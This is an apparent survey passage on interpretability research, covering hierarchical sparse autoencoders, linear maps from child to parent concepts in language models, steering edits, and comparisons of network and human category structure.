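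Grandien and colleagues compared six designs: a standard SAE, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE, the H-SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE, and EWG-SAE, which sets different sparsity weights for separate groups of features. They trained each on image representations from the networks CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B (a language model that also accepts images). Each SAE had about 6,100 features. The H-SAE has built-in links between features, but they had to construct a graph for the other designs.

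1. Record which features are active on a set of images (500,000 for CLIP and DINOv2), keeping the 64 strongest per input. Discard very rare features.
2. For each pair of features, calculate the share of the child's total activation that occurs while the parent is also active. Draw a link if this share is at least 0.9.
3. Remove top-level features with fewer than five descendants, and features that have an implausibly large number of children.
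4. Remove a direct link if a longer path already connects the same two features.

The threshold in step 2 ensures that children rarely appear without their parents, so activation implication is not a meaningful test of these graphs. The links also depend on co-activation, which Cao and colleagues had just shown to be unreliable by itself. But the main differences between the designs remained when Grandien and colleagues changed the threshold or used another similarity measure.

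### Shallow graphs and meaningless levels

The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. A depth of 2 means two levels of features, because the count starts from an artificial root.

| Design | Features in the graph | Maximum depth | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
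| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – |

Only the SAE with nested sparsity had a substantial number of features below the second level, although its features hardly changed after that level, having become clearly more specific between the first and second. About 1,700 of them overlapped with their nearest sibling on more than half of the images where either was active, so some of the lower levels may consist of near-duplicates.

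The standard SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, but its parent and child features were rarely active together. Nested dictionaries improved co-activation, but they mostly produced broad features whose scores for coherence and abstractness were close to random.

The H-SAE's design made parent and child features activate together, but the child features had little meaning. Their coherence was close to the random baseline, and almost none were more specific than their parents, compared with an expected 50% for random pairs. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most activated one of its children had no recognisable theme.

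This is strong evidence that enforcing links doesn't make them meaningful, but weaker evidence against the H-SAE in general. The tested version had only 361 parent features and used 32 of them, or 9%, for each input. Muchane and colleagues also used 32, but from dictionaries of thousands, and they worked on text. With such a large share of parents active at once, each expert in the tested version may have had to respond to a much more mixed set of images.

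Two examples from the SAE with nested sparsity show what the better graphs contain. A feature for birds had many kinds of bird below it, as well as angels, presumably because of their wings and feathers. Its chicken feature branched further into roosters, hens and eggs. A feature for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which look very different but share a word in the captions CLIP learned from. This grouping is wrong as an is-a hierarchy but may accurately describe CLIP, so a hierarchy that matches human categories more closely is not always more faithful to the network.

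### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also identified a softer form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger. The animal example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an input is a + tr, where t is the strength of the dog refinement. If the animal feature has encoder weights a − δr and the dog feature has direction r + δa, the animal feature has an activation of 1 − δt and the dog feature has an activation of t. Reconstruction is perfect as long as the animal feature remains active:

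$$(1 - \delta t)\,a + t\,(r + \delta a) = a + t r$$

With δ = 0.3, the animal feature falls from 0.7 to 0.4 as t rises from 1 to 2. Beyond t = 3.3, the feature is inactive and the absorption is complete. A monitor that requires a minimum activation could miss a clear case of a specific behaviour while catching a vague one.

Nesting doesn't necessarily remove this effect. If t = 1 for all 30 dogs, the small dictionary's error is 30(1 + δ²), while absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by roughly 30λδ. For a small λ, the sum of the error and the penalty is lowest at about δ = λ/2, so training favours a small amount of absorption over none. The SAEs in the evaluation mostly limited the number of active features rather than penalising their strength, so this can't be the whole explanation for the soft absorption found in them.

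The average correlation between parents and their strongest children was above zero for every design that had a graph, but many groups had negative correlations. Only the negative correlations clearly indicate absorption. If all dogs are equally animals, as Park and colleagues' theory implies, the strength of the animal feature should not depend on the strength of the dog feature, and the correlation should be near zero. Activation dominance is also ambiguous, because a network can be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

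### Whether training or the embeddings are the bottleneck

The designs ranked similarly on all three image networks. Grandien and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the main obstacle is how researchers train SAEs, provided that the underlying embeddings contain enough information. Bussmann and colleagues' simulations support part of this conclusion by showing that training alone can hide a hierarchy that exists. Their standard SAE absorbed the parent directions even though the data contained a known hierarchy, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered them.

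The embeddings still matter. The standard SAE's graph had 2,120 features for CLIP but only 833 for DINOv2 and 854 for Gemma 4, and the "pool" group also shows that the network's training influences which links appear. A consistent ranking shows that some SAE designs are better than others, but not how much hierarchy a perfect method would find.

The two factors also interact, according to a calculation by Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*. Suppose that an SAE pays a penalty of λ for each active feature and that an input contains k related child concepts, such as apple, banana and pear. Using k child features costs λk. Using only their parent costs λ plus an error of α² for each child, where α is the size of what distinguishes the child from its family. The parent alone is cheaper when

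$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Because α depends on the embeddings and can vary between families, training an SAE with a single penalty λ can preserve the children in one family and merge them in another. In SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M, the gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted order across WordNet families. On families held back for the final test, the partial correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11.

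Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure. They also propose fixing the top of the hierarchy in advance and discovering the lower levels.

### Starting from labelled concepts

Hierarchical concept embedding models already work in roughly this way. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts from a classifier that first predicts labelled concepts, such as "contains vegetables", then chooses an answer using only those predictions and the concepts' embeddings. The classifier learns two embeddings for each concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent.

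To find more specific concepts, the method trains separate SAEs on the embeddings of images with and without vegetables. Each feature becomes a new label, and inspection may show that it means "contains onions". The method then trains a new classifier with both levels of concepts. The classifier estimates the probability of the parent concept partly from its most likely child, and a person can correct either level. If someone confirms that an image contains onions, the model also marks vegetables as present. This hierarchy is true set inclusion, because every image that contains onions also contains vegetables.

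On five datasets, the new model's predictions matched human labels left out of the original training with average scores of 0.85 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores include only the features that had already matched a left-out label reasonably well, so they don't measure how many features were meaningless. Accuracy on the main task stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's. In a separate study, 20 participants judged the new concept to be an example of its parent, or the same thing, in 68% of cases, compared with 4% for random words, which are an easy baseline to beat. Participants agreed that the images fitted the concept's automatically generated name in only 55% of cases.

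*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) added another level with an SAE similar to the H-SAE. In artificial kitchen scenes, the SAE found concepts such as "apple" with an average score of 0.80 and narrower ones such as "red apple" with 0.79. Labels make the top level dependable, but the method can't show what hierarchy an ordinary network has formed, because someone has to choose the labels in advance and this classifier is built to use the hierarchy.

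### Complete explanations and practical monitors

A full graph of a network's concepts would be most useful for explaining the network completely, but some researchers now have more practical aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who helped develop the Matryoshka SAE, said his team had turned to testable tasks that address safety problems in today's models.

Practical work may need only some of the seven requirements. Grandien and colleagues consider meaning and structure most important for exploring a network's concepts, and co-activation most important for steering once a parent and child are known to make sense. Co-activation is also most important for safety monitoring, where absorption would cause missed cases. The newer designs' low absorption rates are encouraging, but they come from first-letter tests, so developers would have to measure absorption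 again on the behaviour they want to detect.

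## Whether language models use the hierarchies found in them

A dictionary of features can show that a model represents both "dog" and "animal", but not that it relies on one to draw conclusions about the other. To test whether it does, researchers can change a concept's parent inside the model and check whether its answers about higher levels change, or give the model a new fact about a category and check whether it applies the fact to the category's members. Park and colleagues' steering test covered only the final layer and single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Masaki Sakata and colleagues intervened on whole hierarchies in earlier layers and included names that span several tokens.

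### A linear map from child to parent

Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, builds on an idea from Evan Hernandez and colleagues in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). When a model completes "Paris is located in the country of", its layers turn the vector for "Paris" into a vector for "France". This computation is nonlinear, but a linear map may approximate it:

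$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

Here s is the vector at the last token of the child's name in one layer, and R(s) is the predicted vector for the parent in a later layer. The researchers estimate W from a few examples. For each example, they calculate a table of derivatives (the Jacobian), which shows how a small change in each coordinate of s would change each coordinate of the parent's vector. W is the average of these tables, and b is the average of what remains. The approximation fails for some relations. When the relation was between a company and its chief executive, no linear method matched more than 6% of the language model GPT-J's answers, although the model named 69 of the executives correctly.

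In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) inverted the map to get a direction for each parent concept.

1. Invert W approximately, keeping only the directions that it transmits most strongly. This gives the low-rank pseudo-inverse $W^\dagger$.
2. Apply it to the parent's vector o, average $W^\dagger(o - b)$ over the examples, and scale the result to length 1. For France, call this vector $v_{\text{France}}$.
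3. To classify a child, choose the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's.
4. To steer the model from Japan to France, change the child's vector h at every layer to

$$h + \beta \lVert h \rVert\,(v_{\text{France}} - v_{\text{Japan}})$$

where β sets the strength of the edit.

A full inverse would amplify errors. If W shrinks vectors in some direction to a hundredth of their length, the inverse multiplies the results by 100, so an error of 0.02 in the parent's vector can become an error of 2.

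In Llama 2 7B, these directions classified 81% of subjects correctly and steered 78% of answers, compared with 73% and 69% for a linear classifier trained on the same kind of vectors. This is probably because the derivatives give more weight to directions that affect later layers, while a classifier can use anything that correlates with the label.

The map may still not represent the relation itself. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. For example, the map for the typical gender of an occupation partly worked for university degrees, and vice versa. They concluded that these maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country. A map from cities to countries may therefore extract "country" without representing the relation "parent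 of".

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, also criticise the derivatives as a crude approximation. They trained a linear layer directly to reproduce the model's answers and found linear relations that the older method had missed. But the fit varied between models. For a sentence's tense, it was close in Llama 3.1 8B but much looser in Gemma 2 2B.

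### Five domains and four models

Sakata and colleagues used hierarchies of locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics, with three or four levels below the root. One chain runs from panther through Carnivora to mammal, and another from Toyota through automotive company to company. They kept only the links that a model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the results don't cover links that the model got wrong. They fitted a separate map to eight examples for each domain and level, making 12 maps per model. They then tested the maps on held-out subtrees, so that a map could not succeed merely because its training examples included neighbouring concepts.

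The table gives averages over the five domains. Steering succeeds if the new parent gets a higher score than the original one.

| Model | Accuracy, map | Accuracy, linear classifier | Steering, map | Steering, linear classifier | Steering, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.0034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.0014 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.0012 |
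| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.0136 |

The linear classifier is a more informative baseline for steering than a random direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction has little effect on any particular answer, so almost any meaningful direction would beat it. The control that Sakata and colleagues used for accuracy is weaker still. They gave every test item a wrong parent, and the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.007. But they kept the maps they had fitted to the real hierarchy, which still pointed to the right parents, so accuracy was bound to fall. Fitting new maps to a shuffled hierarchy would show how well the method can score without the real one.

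The success rate also makes steering look more precise than it was. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent was the top answer in only 31% of cases after the edit, up from 1% before it. When the researchers applied the same edits to items that belonged to neither parent, 21% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

The edit worked better in early layers than in middle ones. Changing only layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B gave a success rate of 0.40, compared with 0.04 for layers 12 to 21. By the middle layers, the model may already have copied the relevant information to other positions in the text.

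### Why Qwen3 14B matters

Hierarchies were almost equally easy to decode from Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the edits worked much less often in Qwen3 14B. For organisms, decoding accuracy was 0.76 in Qwen3 14B and 0.72 in Llama, while steering success was 0.12 in Qwen3 14B and 0.57 in Llama. From accuracy alone, the two models would appear to use their hierarchies equally.

Despite the low rate, Qwen3 14B may still use its hierarchy, either through other directions or by combining the information in a nonlinear way. In this model, the map had little advantage over simply averaging the vectors of each parent's children, with steering rates of 0.35 and 0.31 respectively. Steering success also depended on the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, it rose from 0.47 to about 0.72 when the model completed a sentence such as "a panther is a" instead of choosing from a list.

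Further training can also widen the gap. The instruction-tuned versions of the two Llama models lost 0.04 to 0.05 in accuracy but 0.07 to 0.10 in steering success.

### Different subspaces with a similar arrangement

Sakata and colleagues tested whether the domains share one representation of hierarchy by fitting maps to one domain and testing them on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but steering success dropped sharply, to nearly zero for some pairs of domains. They also compared the subspaces spanned by the directions in the child's space that each map transmits most strongly, measuring their overlap with the same formula as Nava and Wyart. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them.

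Sharing a map across levels did much less harm than sharing it across domains.

| Maps for Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| One per level, shared across domains | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| One per domain, shared across levels | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One per domain and level | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Within a domain, moving up one level is therefore a similar operation at different depths, as we would expect in a coherent hierarchy. But there is little sign of a general "is-a" operation that the model uses across domains, which fits Christ and colleagues' view that linear maps extract particular properties.

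Although the subspaces differ, the points inside them may be arranged similarly. Concepts in one domain have no counterparts in another, so the researchers used persistent homology, which doesn't require matching points. This method grows a ball around every point. As the balls overlap, separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The radii at which this happens summarise the shape of the point cloud, and the Wasserstein distance measures how much two such summaries differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline of either random vectors or nouns from ordinary text.

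In this comparison, the points for the hierarchical domains came from the inverted maps, while those for the nouns came straight from the model, so some of the similarity between domains could come from the inversion. Putting a flat set of categories through the same procedure would be a better control.

### Moving Tokyo to France

The strongest test in the study changes only a child's direct parent and then checks the model's answers about its higher ancestors. If we replace Japan with France as the parent of Tokyo, the region should change from Eastern Asia to Western Europe and the continent from Asia to Europe. If we replace Japan with China, only the country should change, so a method that disrupts every level would fail this case.

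Sakata and colleagues edited the vector for the place name and asked about each level in a separate prompt, with examples showing which level they wanted. The table gives the success rates for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B, with Tokyo as an example of the three kinds of edit.

| New parent for Tokyo | Country (1 step) | Region (2 steps) | Continent (3 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.42 changes | 0.85 stays | 0.85 stays |
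| Singapore | 0.32 changes | 0.55 changes | 0.85 stays |
| France | 0.30 changes | 0.56 changes | 0.63 changes |

One successful edit moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Without an edit, the new labels almost never ranked above the old ones, so the intervention caused the changes. The high rates for labels that should stay the same are weaker evidence, since an edit that did nothing would also preserve most of them. Edits of the French kind that used a linear classifier's directions changed the three levels in only 14%, 33% and 37% of cases.

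Most failed edits had too little effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top answer stayed the same in 86% of failed edits across all domains. After the edit towards France, for example, the model still gave Japan as Tokyo's country. One fixed vector per parent may be too crude for every child. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found that a change of context moves each word's vector in its own direction, and no single direction accounts for most of the movement.

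A city is part of a country rather than a kind of country, so the results for organisms are a better test of an is-a hierarchy. In the next table, both the parent and the grandparent should change.

| Model | Parent changed | Grandparent changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.02 | 0.80 |

These rates come from about 50 organisms per model. The edits worked much less often on research topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits that should have changed all three levels never changed the direct parent, and changed the two higher levels in 13% and 17% of cases.

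### Why higher levels change more often

The success rate rises with distance, from 0.30 for the country to 0.56 for the region and 0.63 for the continent. If the model worked out the region from the country and the continent from the region, the rate should normally fall, because a failure at the country would prevent the later changes. All three rates cover the same places, so the region changed without the country in at least 26% of cases. The model could therefore place a city in Japan in one answer and in Western Europe in another. The pattern is even clearer in Qwen3 14B, where the edited parent never changed for 30 people but the grandparent changed in 57% of cases.

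This pattern would make sense if each country's vector were a sum that included a component for its continent, as in Park and colleagues' theory. Replacing Japan's vector with France's would then also replace Asia with Europe, and the model could get the new continent directly from the edited vector instead of computing it from the country.

The model may also favour its original answer more strongly at one level than at another. Suppose its log-odds favour Japan over France by 6 and Eastern Asia over Western Europe by 3. An edit that lowers both by 4 will change the region but not the country. Because of such thresholds, the rates can't completely rule out gradual stepwise inference, in which a partial change to the country is enough to change the region.

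The results therefore show that one edit can affect several levels in a consistent direction, but not that the model moves through the hierarchy step by step. Sakata and colleagues make the same distinction. A more specific test would remove the edit's components along the region and continent vectors, leaving only what distinguishes France from other European countries. If Tokyo's continent still changed, the model would have to derive the continent from the country.

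### Inheriting a new property

Tests of property inheritance use a model's outputs to check whether it applies a hierarchy. A model that learns that a wug is a beaver should infer that a wug has a flat tail. *COMPS* (2022) introduced pairs of sentences that test this inference, and the hardest ones add a distracting second animal: "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla. Therefore, a wug has a flat tail." A model passes if it assigns the conclusion a higher probability with "wug" than with "dax". Early language models performed very poorly on these items.

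Examples in the prompt help, but if the right animal always comes first in them, a model can answer by position. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) tested 12 models with up to six examples and reversed the order in half of the tests. With the original sentences, most models improved until they did about as well as on known animals. When the question was "Which one of them has a flat tail?", many chose the position that had been right in the examples. Models trained to follow instructions relied on position less, but did not avoid it completely. A correct answer in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the category.

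### Category membership or similarity

Even a model that avoids such shortcuts might rely on similarity instead of is-a links, as people may do when they compare features. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) separates the two explanations by including cases where they conflict. For example, a bee is closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82) on a similarity measure derived from human judgements.

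Four models answered questions such as whether corgis are "daxable" given that dogs are. Because the property is invented, the models could not recall the answer. When negative examples were chosen using this similarity measure, the models' answers agreed with category membership in 79–85% of cases (chance is 50%). But the probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.68. On average, the models still favoured "yes" for dissimilar members and, with one exception, "no" for similar non-members. Membership therefore mostly determined the answer, while similarity affected how strongly the models favoured it.

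The researchers then used distributed alignment search to look for the part of the model's state that represents the judgement "B is a kind of A". The method learns a subspace and copies its contents from the run on one prompt into the run on another. If the subspace represents this judgement, copying it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes". The method worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B.

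Across the four models, the best swaps produced the predicted answer in 80–85% of ordinary cases but only 63–67% of cases where membership and similarity conflicted. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models' representations entangle membership with similarity. When similarity was measured by the contexts in which words occur, the drop was only 3 to 5 percentage points, so the strength of this evidence depends on how similarity is measured. Some of the drop may also reflect errors elsewhere in the model rather than entanglement within the subspace, because a swap can't reliably produce the right answer where the model itself tends to answer wrongly.

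If concept vectors are sums of components, similarity and category membership are likely to be somewhat entangled, because a component shared by all birds makes them similar and also marks them as birds. Sobotka and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on invented taxonomies, using only the properties that related entities share, then introduced a new property in the prompt. The models extended it to the nearest relative of the entity that had it, so they used what they had learned. But the training text defined each category only by its shared properties, so a model that compared properties would give the same answers as one that had stored a category. When the prompt implied a different grouping, the models came to follow the prompt instead.

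### When the model knows only the category

Changing an item's category label separates the two explanations better, because everything else the model has learned about the item still supports the old category. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) made 976 such changes to Llama 2 7B. If a cobra is relabelled as a dog, for instance, the model should predict that it barks. The table includes only properties that differ between the old and new categories. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

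| Method | New category accepted | New properties inferred |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on the new label | 98% | 23% |
| ROME, a targeted change to the weights | 78% | 43% |
| Asking the model to imagine the change | 100% | 47% |

People asked to imagine the same kind of changes inferred 86% of the new properties. The model applied the new label much more often than it inferred the properties that follow from it, so a successful edit of a parent doesn't show that the rest of the hierarchy has changed too. The low score in the last row means that damage from editing can't be the whole explanation. A model that relied mainly on the is-a link would have scored higher, although Llama 2 is now an old model.

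Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also removed the competing knowledge by replacing the words in a realistic hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense. They gave the hierarchy to Gemini 1.5 Flash either as training data or in the prompt. For some categories, the only fact available was the name of the parent category, so the model had to infer everything else from that link. Questions about these categories remained very difficult with both methods, and putting the information in the prompt improved the results only minimally.

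The model did better on deductions about categories when more facts about them were available. After fine-tuning, it could sometimes reverse a statement such as "birds include eagles", which models often fail to do with isolated facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts, such as eagles having wings, give the model another way to reach the answer. This depends on associations between properties, which the model can't use when it has only the parent category to work from.

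## How the levels in networks compare with human ones

The levels of abstraction in a network can differ from human ones. A network might place lizards near leaves because their colours and textures are similar, while people group lizards with other animals. Researchers test for such differences by giving people and networks the same similarity-judgement tasks, or by checking whether a network's clusters match human categories. The results depend heavily on the level of generality, the type of network and the measurement.

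### Broad and fine distinctions in images

In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that differs most from the other two. To give a network the same task, researchers calculate the dot product of its embeddings for each pair of pictures. The network's odd one out is the picture that is not in the pair with the highest dot product. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture.

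*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used this task to compare networks with 473 people on photographs from ImageNet. Five people judged each triplet of pictures, and a network's answer counted as right if it agreed with the majority. The second column of the table shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

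| Pictures in the triplet | Agreement between people | Standard models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| All from one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Standard models did best at recognising that two pictures belong to the same category, which is close to what image classifiers learn to do. One such classifier scored barely above chance on triplets of pictures from three different categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that vision models capture similarity between closely related things but represent broad relations, such as that between dogs and fish, much less systematically.

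The scores support this more clearly for some models than for others. The weakest classifier fell short of human agreement by 26 percentage points on broad distinctions and 20 on fine ones. DINOv2 fell short by 5 and 8 points, so its gap was larger on fine distinctions. The broad triplets also combine categories at random, and some, such as lemons, a telephone booth and a gazelle, have no obvious answer. None of the three tests isolates an intermediate level, such as mammals within animals.

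Training on language did not close the gap. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accept both images and text, scored about as high as the better vision models, or slightly higher, but far below the retrained ones.

### Retraining on simulated human judgements

Collecting enough human judgements to retrain a large network would be expensive, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used an existing set to generate more.

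1. They took SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, and fitted a linear map that made its embeddings reproduce human odd-one-out choices. The choices came from THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. SigLIP with this map served as the teacher.
2. They divided ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's embeddings. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
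3. For each triplet, they used the teacher's embeddings z to calculate the probability that a person would pair pictures i and j:

$$P(i,j) = \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_j)}{\exp(z_i^\top z_j) + \exp(z_i^\top z_k) + \exp(z_j^\top z_k)}$$

4. They trained other vision models to match these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The retrained models agreed with the majority on broad distinctions more often than individual people did. This is possible because the teacher had learned from the average of many people's choices, while any one person has idiosyncrasies. After retraining, pictures from the same narrow category were closer together, and pictures from different broad categories were further apart. In one model, for example, lizards moved away from plants and fruits and towards other animals.

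Retraining also helped with other tasks. When models had to classify images after seeing one example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of the gain for smaller models may come from learning from a stronger model, regardless of how closely that model agrees with people.

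The first step, a linear map, by itself raised SigLIP's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the estimated maximum of 66.7%. Much of the information needed for human-like judgements was therefore already in the embeddings, but ordinary dot products gave it too little weight. As with language models, the measured geometry depends on the choice of inner product. A low score on the odd-one-out task shows that the space is arranged differently from human similarity judgements, but the network may still have information about broad categories.

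### Dimensions behind the judgements

Two systems can agree on the odd one out for different reasons. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for these reasons by summarising each system's choices with a small number of dimensions. Each object has a score of zero or more on every dimension, and objects with high scores on the same dimensions count as similar. Human choices required 68 dimensions and those of the image classifier VGG-16 required 70.

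The similarities between objects in the network had a correlation of 0.55 with those in humans. But most human dimensions were about meaning, such as being an animal, whereas more of the network's were about appearance or a mixture of appearance and meaning. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ. The network's animal dimension was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh, presumably because these objects often appear in pictures with animals. A label such as "animal" can therefore make a network's dimension look more like a human concept than it is.

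The bias towards appearance was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already found that image-text models matched human choices well on an animal-related dimension, while models trained only on ImageNet did worst.

Similar methods have produced human-like dimensions from the answers of language models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that compared human odd-one-out choices with those of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. The researchers found 66 dimensions for each system. The models' dimensions, which included "animal-related", aligned strongly with the human ones. However, these dimensions come from the models' answers, which need not reflect the geometry of any particular layer.

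The match also varies with the kind of concept. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models came close to human ratings on dimensions such as emotion but did worse on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, and the study linked its gains to training on images.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found human-like dimensions in the internal vectors of language models. For each of 32 scales, such as soft–hard, they averaged the differences between the vectors for ten pairs of opposites. They then projected the vectors of 360 words onto the resulting direction. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the projections' correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8, depending on the scale, and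 were slightly lower in the larger model.

The directions also overlapped in human-like ways. If people tended to rate the same words as both beautiful and soft, the directions for those two scales were similar. Steering a word towards "beautiful" then made the model more likely to call it soft. This is good evidence that the geometry affects the model's answers. But these scales describe properties, and softness is no more general than beauty, so the results provide little evidence about whether the model has human-like levels of generality.

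### Compression and meaning

A category compresses information by treating different things alike. "Bird" covers robins and penguins but leaves out what distinguishes them. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether language models make this trade-off the way people do. They tested more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments.

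They first compared categories by using k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and word2vec and GloVe did about as well as modern language models. Human-like categories therefore don't require a large model, which fits Nava and Wyart's explanation based on co-occurrence. The test used one set of categories at a time, so it does not show whether the clusters nest inside broader ones.

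The trade-off itself is the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |c| \log_2 |c|}_{\text{complexity}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

Here |X| is the number of items, |c| is the number in cluster c, $e_i$ is the embedding of item i and $\bar e_c$ is the average embedding in cluster c. Complexity is the number of bits a cluster label gives about which item it refers to, so it is lower for broader clusters. Distortion is lower when the items in each cluster lie close together. Shani and colleagues set β to 1.

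The models' clusters had a lower total than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning.

However, k-means chooses clusters to reduce distortion, so the comparison favours it. Suppose an embedding places robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 4, salmon at 5 and trout at 6 on a line. People would separate the three birds from the two fish, but k-means with two clusters would group the penguin with the fish.

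| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and fish | 0.97 | 1.83 | 2.80 |
| K-means | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

The lower total shows only that k-means worked as intended, since it would normally beat human categories on random vectors too. A fairer test would be to build a space from human similarity judgements, run k-means in it, and check whether k-means beats human categories by a smaller margin there than in a model's space.

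### Typicality

People judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. Shani and colleagues found that language models reflect these judgments only weakly. They measured the cosine similarity between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with human typicality ratings. For input vectors, the rank correlation was 0.38 in BERT and below 0.15 in most models that generate text. The correlation was even lower in the layers that best matched human categories.

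This result is less vulnerable to the objection about k-means, but it depends on cosine similarity being a good measure of typicality. It may not be, because a text-generating model's input vectors only need to contain information that later layers can use. Park and colleagues' theory also predicts that all members of a category project equally onto the category's direction. If so, typicality would have to appear elsewhere in the vectors. Kozlowski and Boutyline obtained much higher correlations from Llama models by building directions for specific properties, although they did not test typicality. Researchers could build a typicality direction in a similar way, by averaging the differences between typical and atypical members of several categories, and test it on a new category.

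Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their method requires access to a model's internal vectors, so it is unclear whether the most capable models have the same weakness.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

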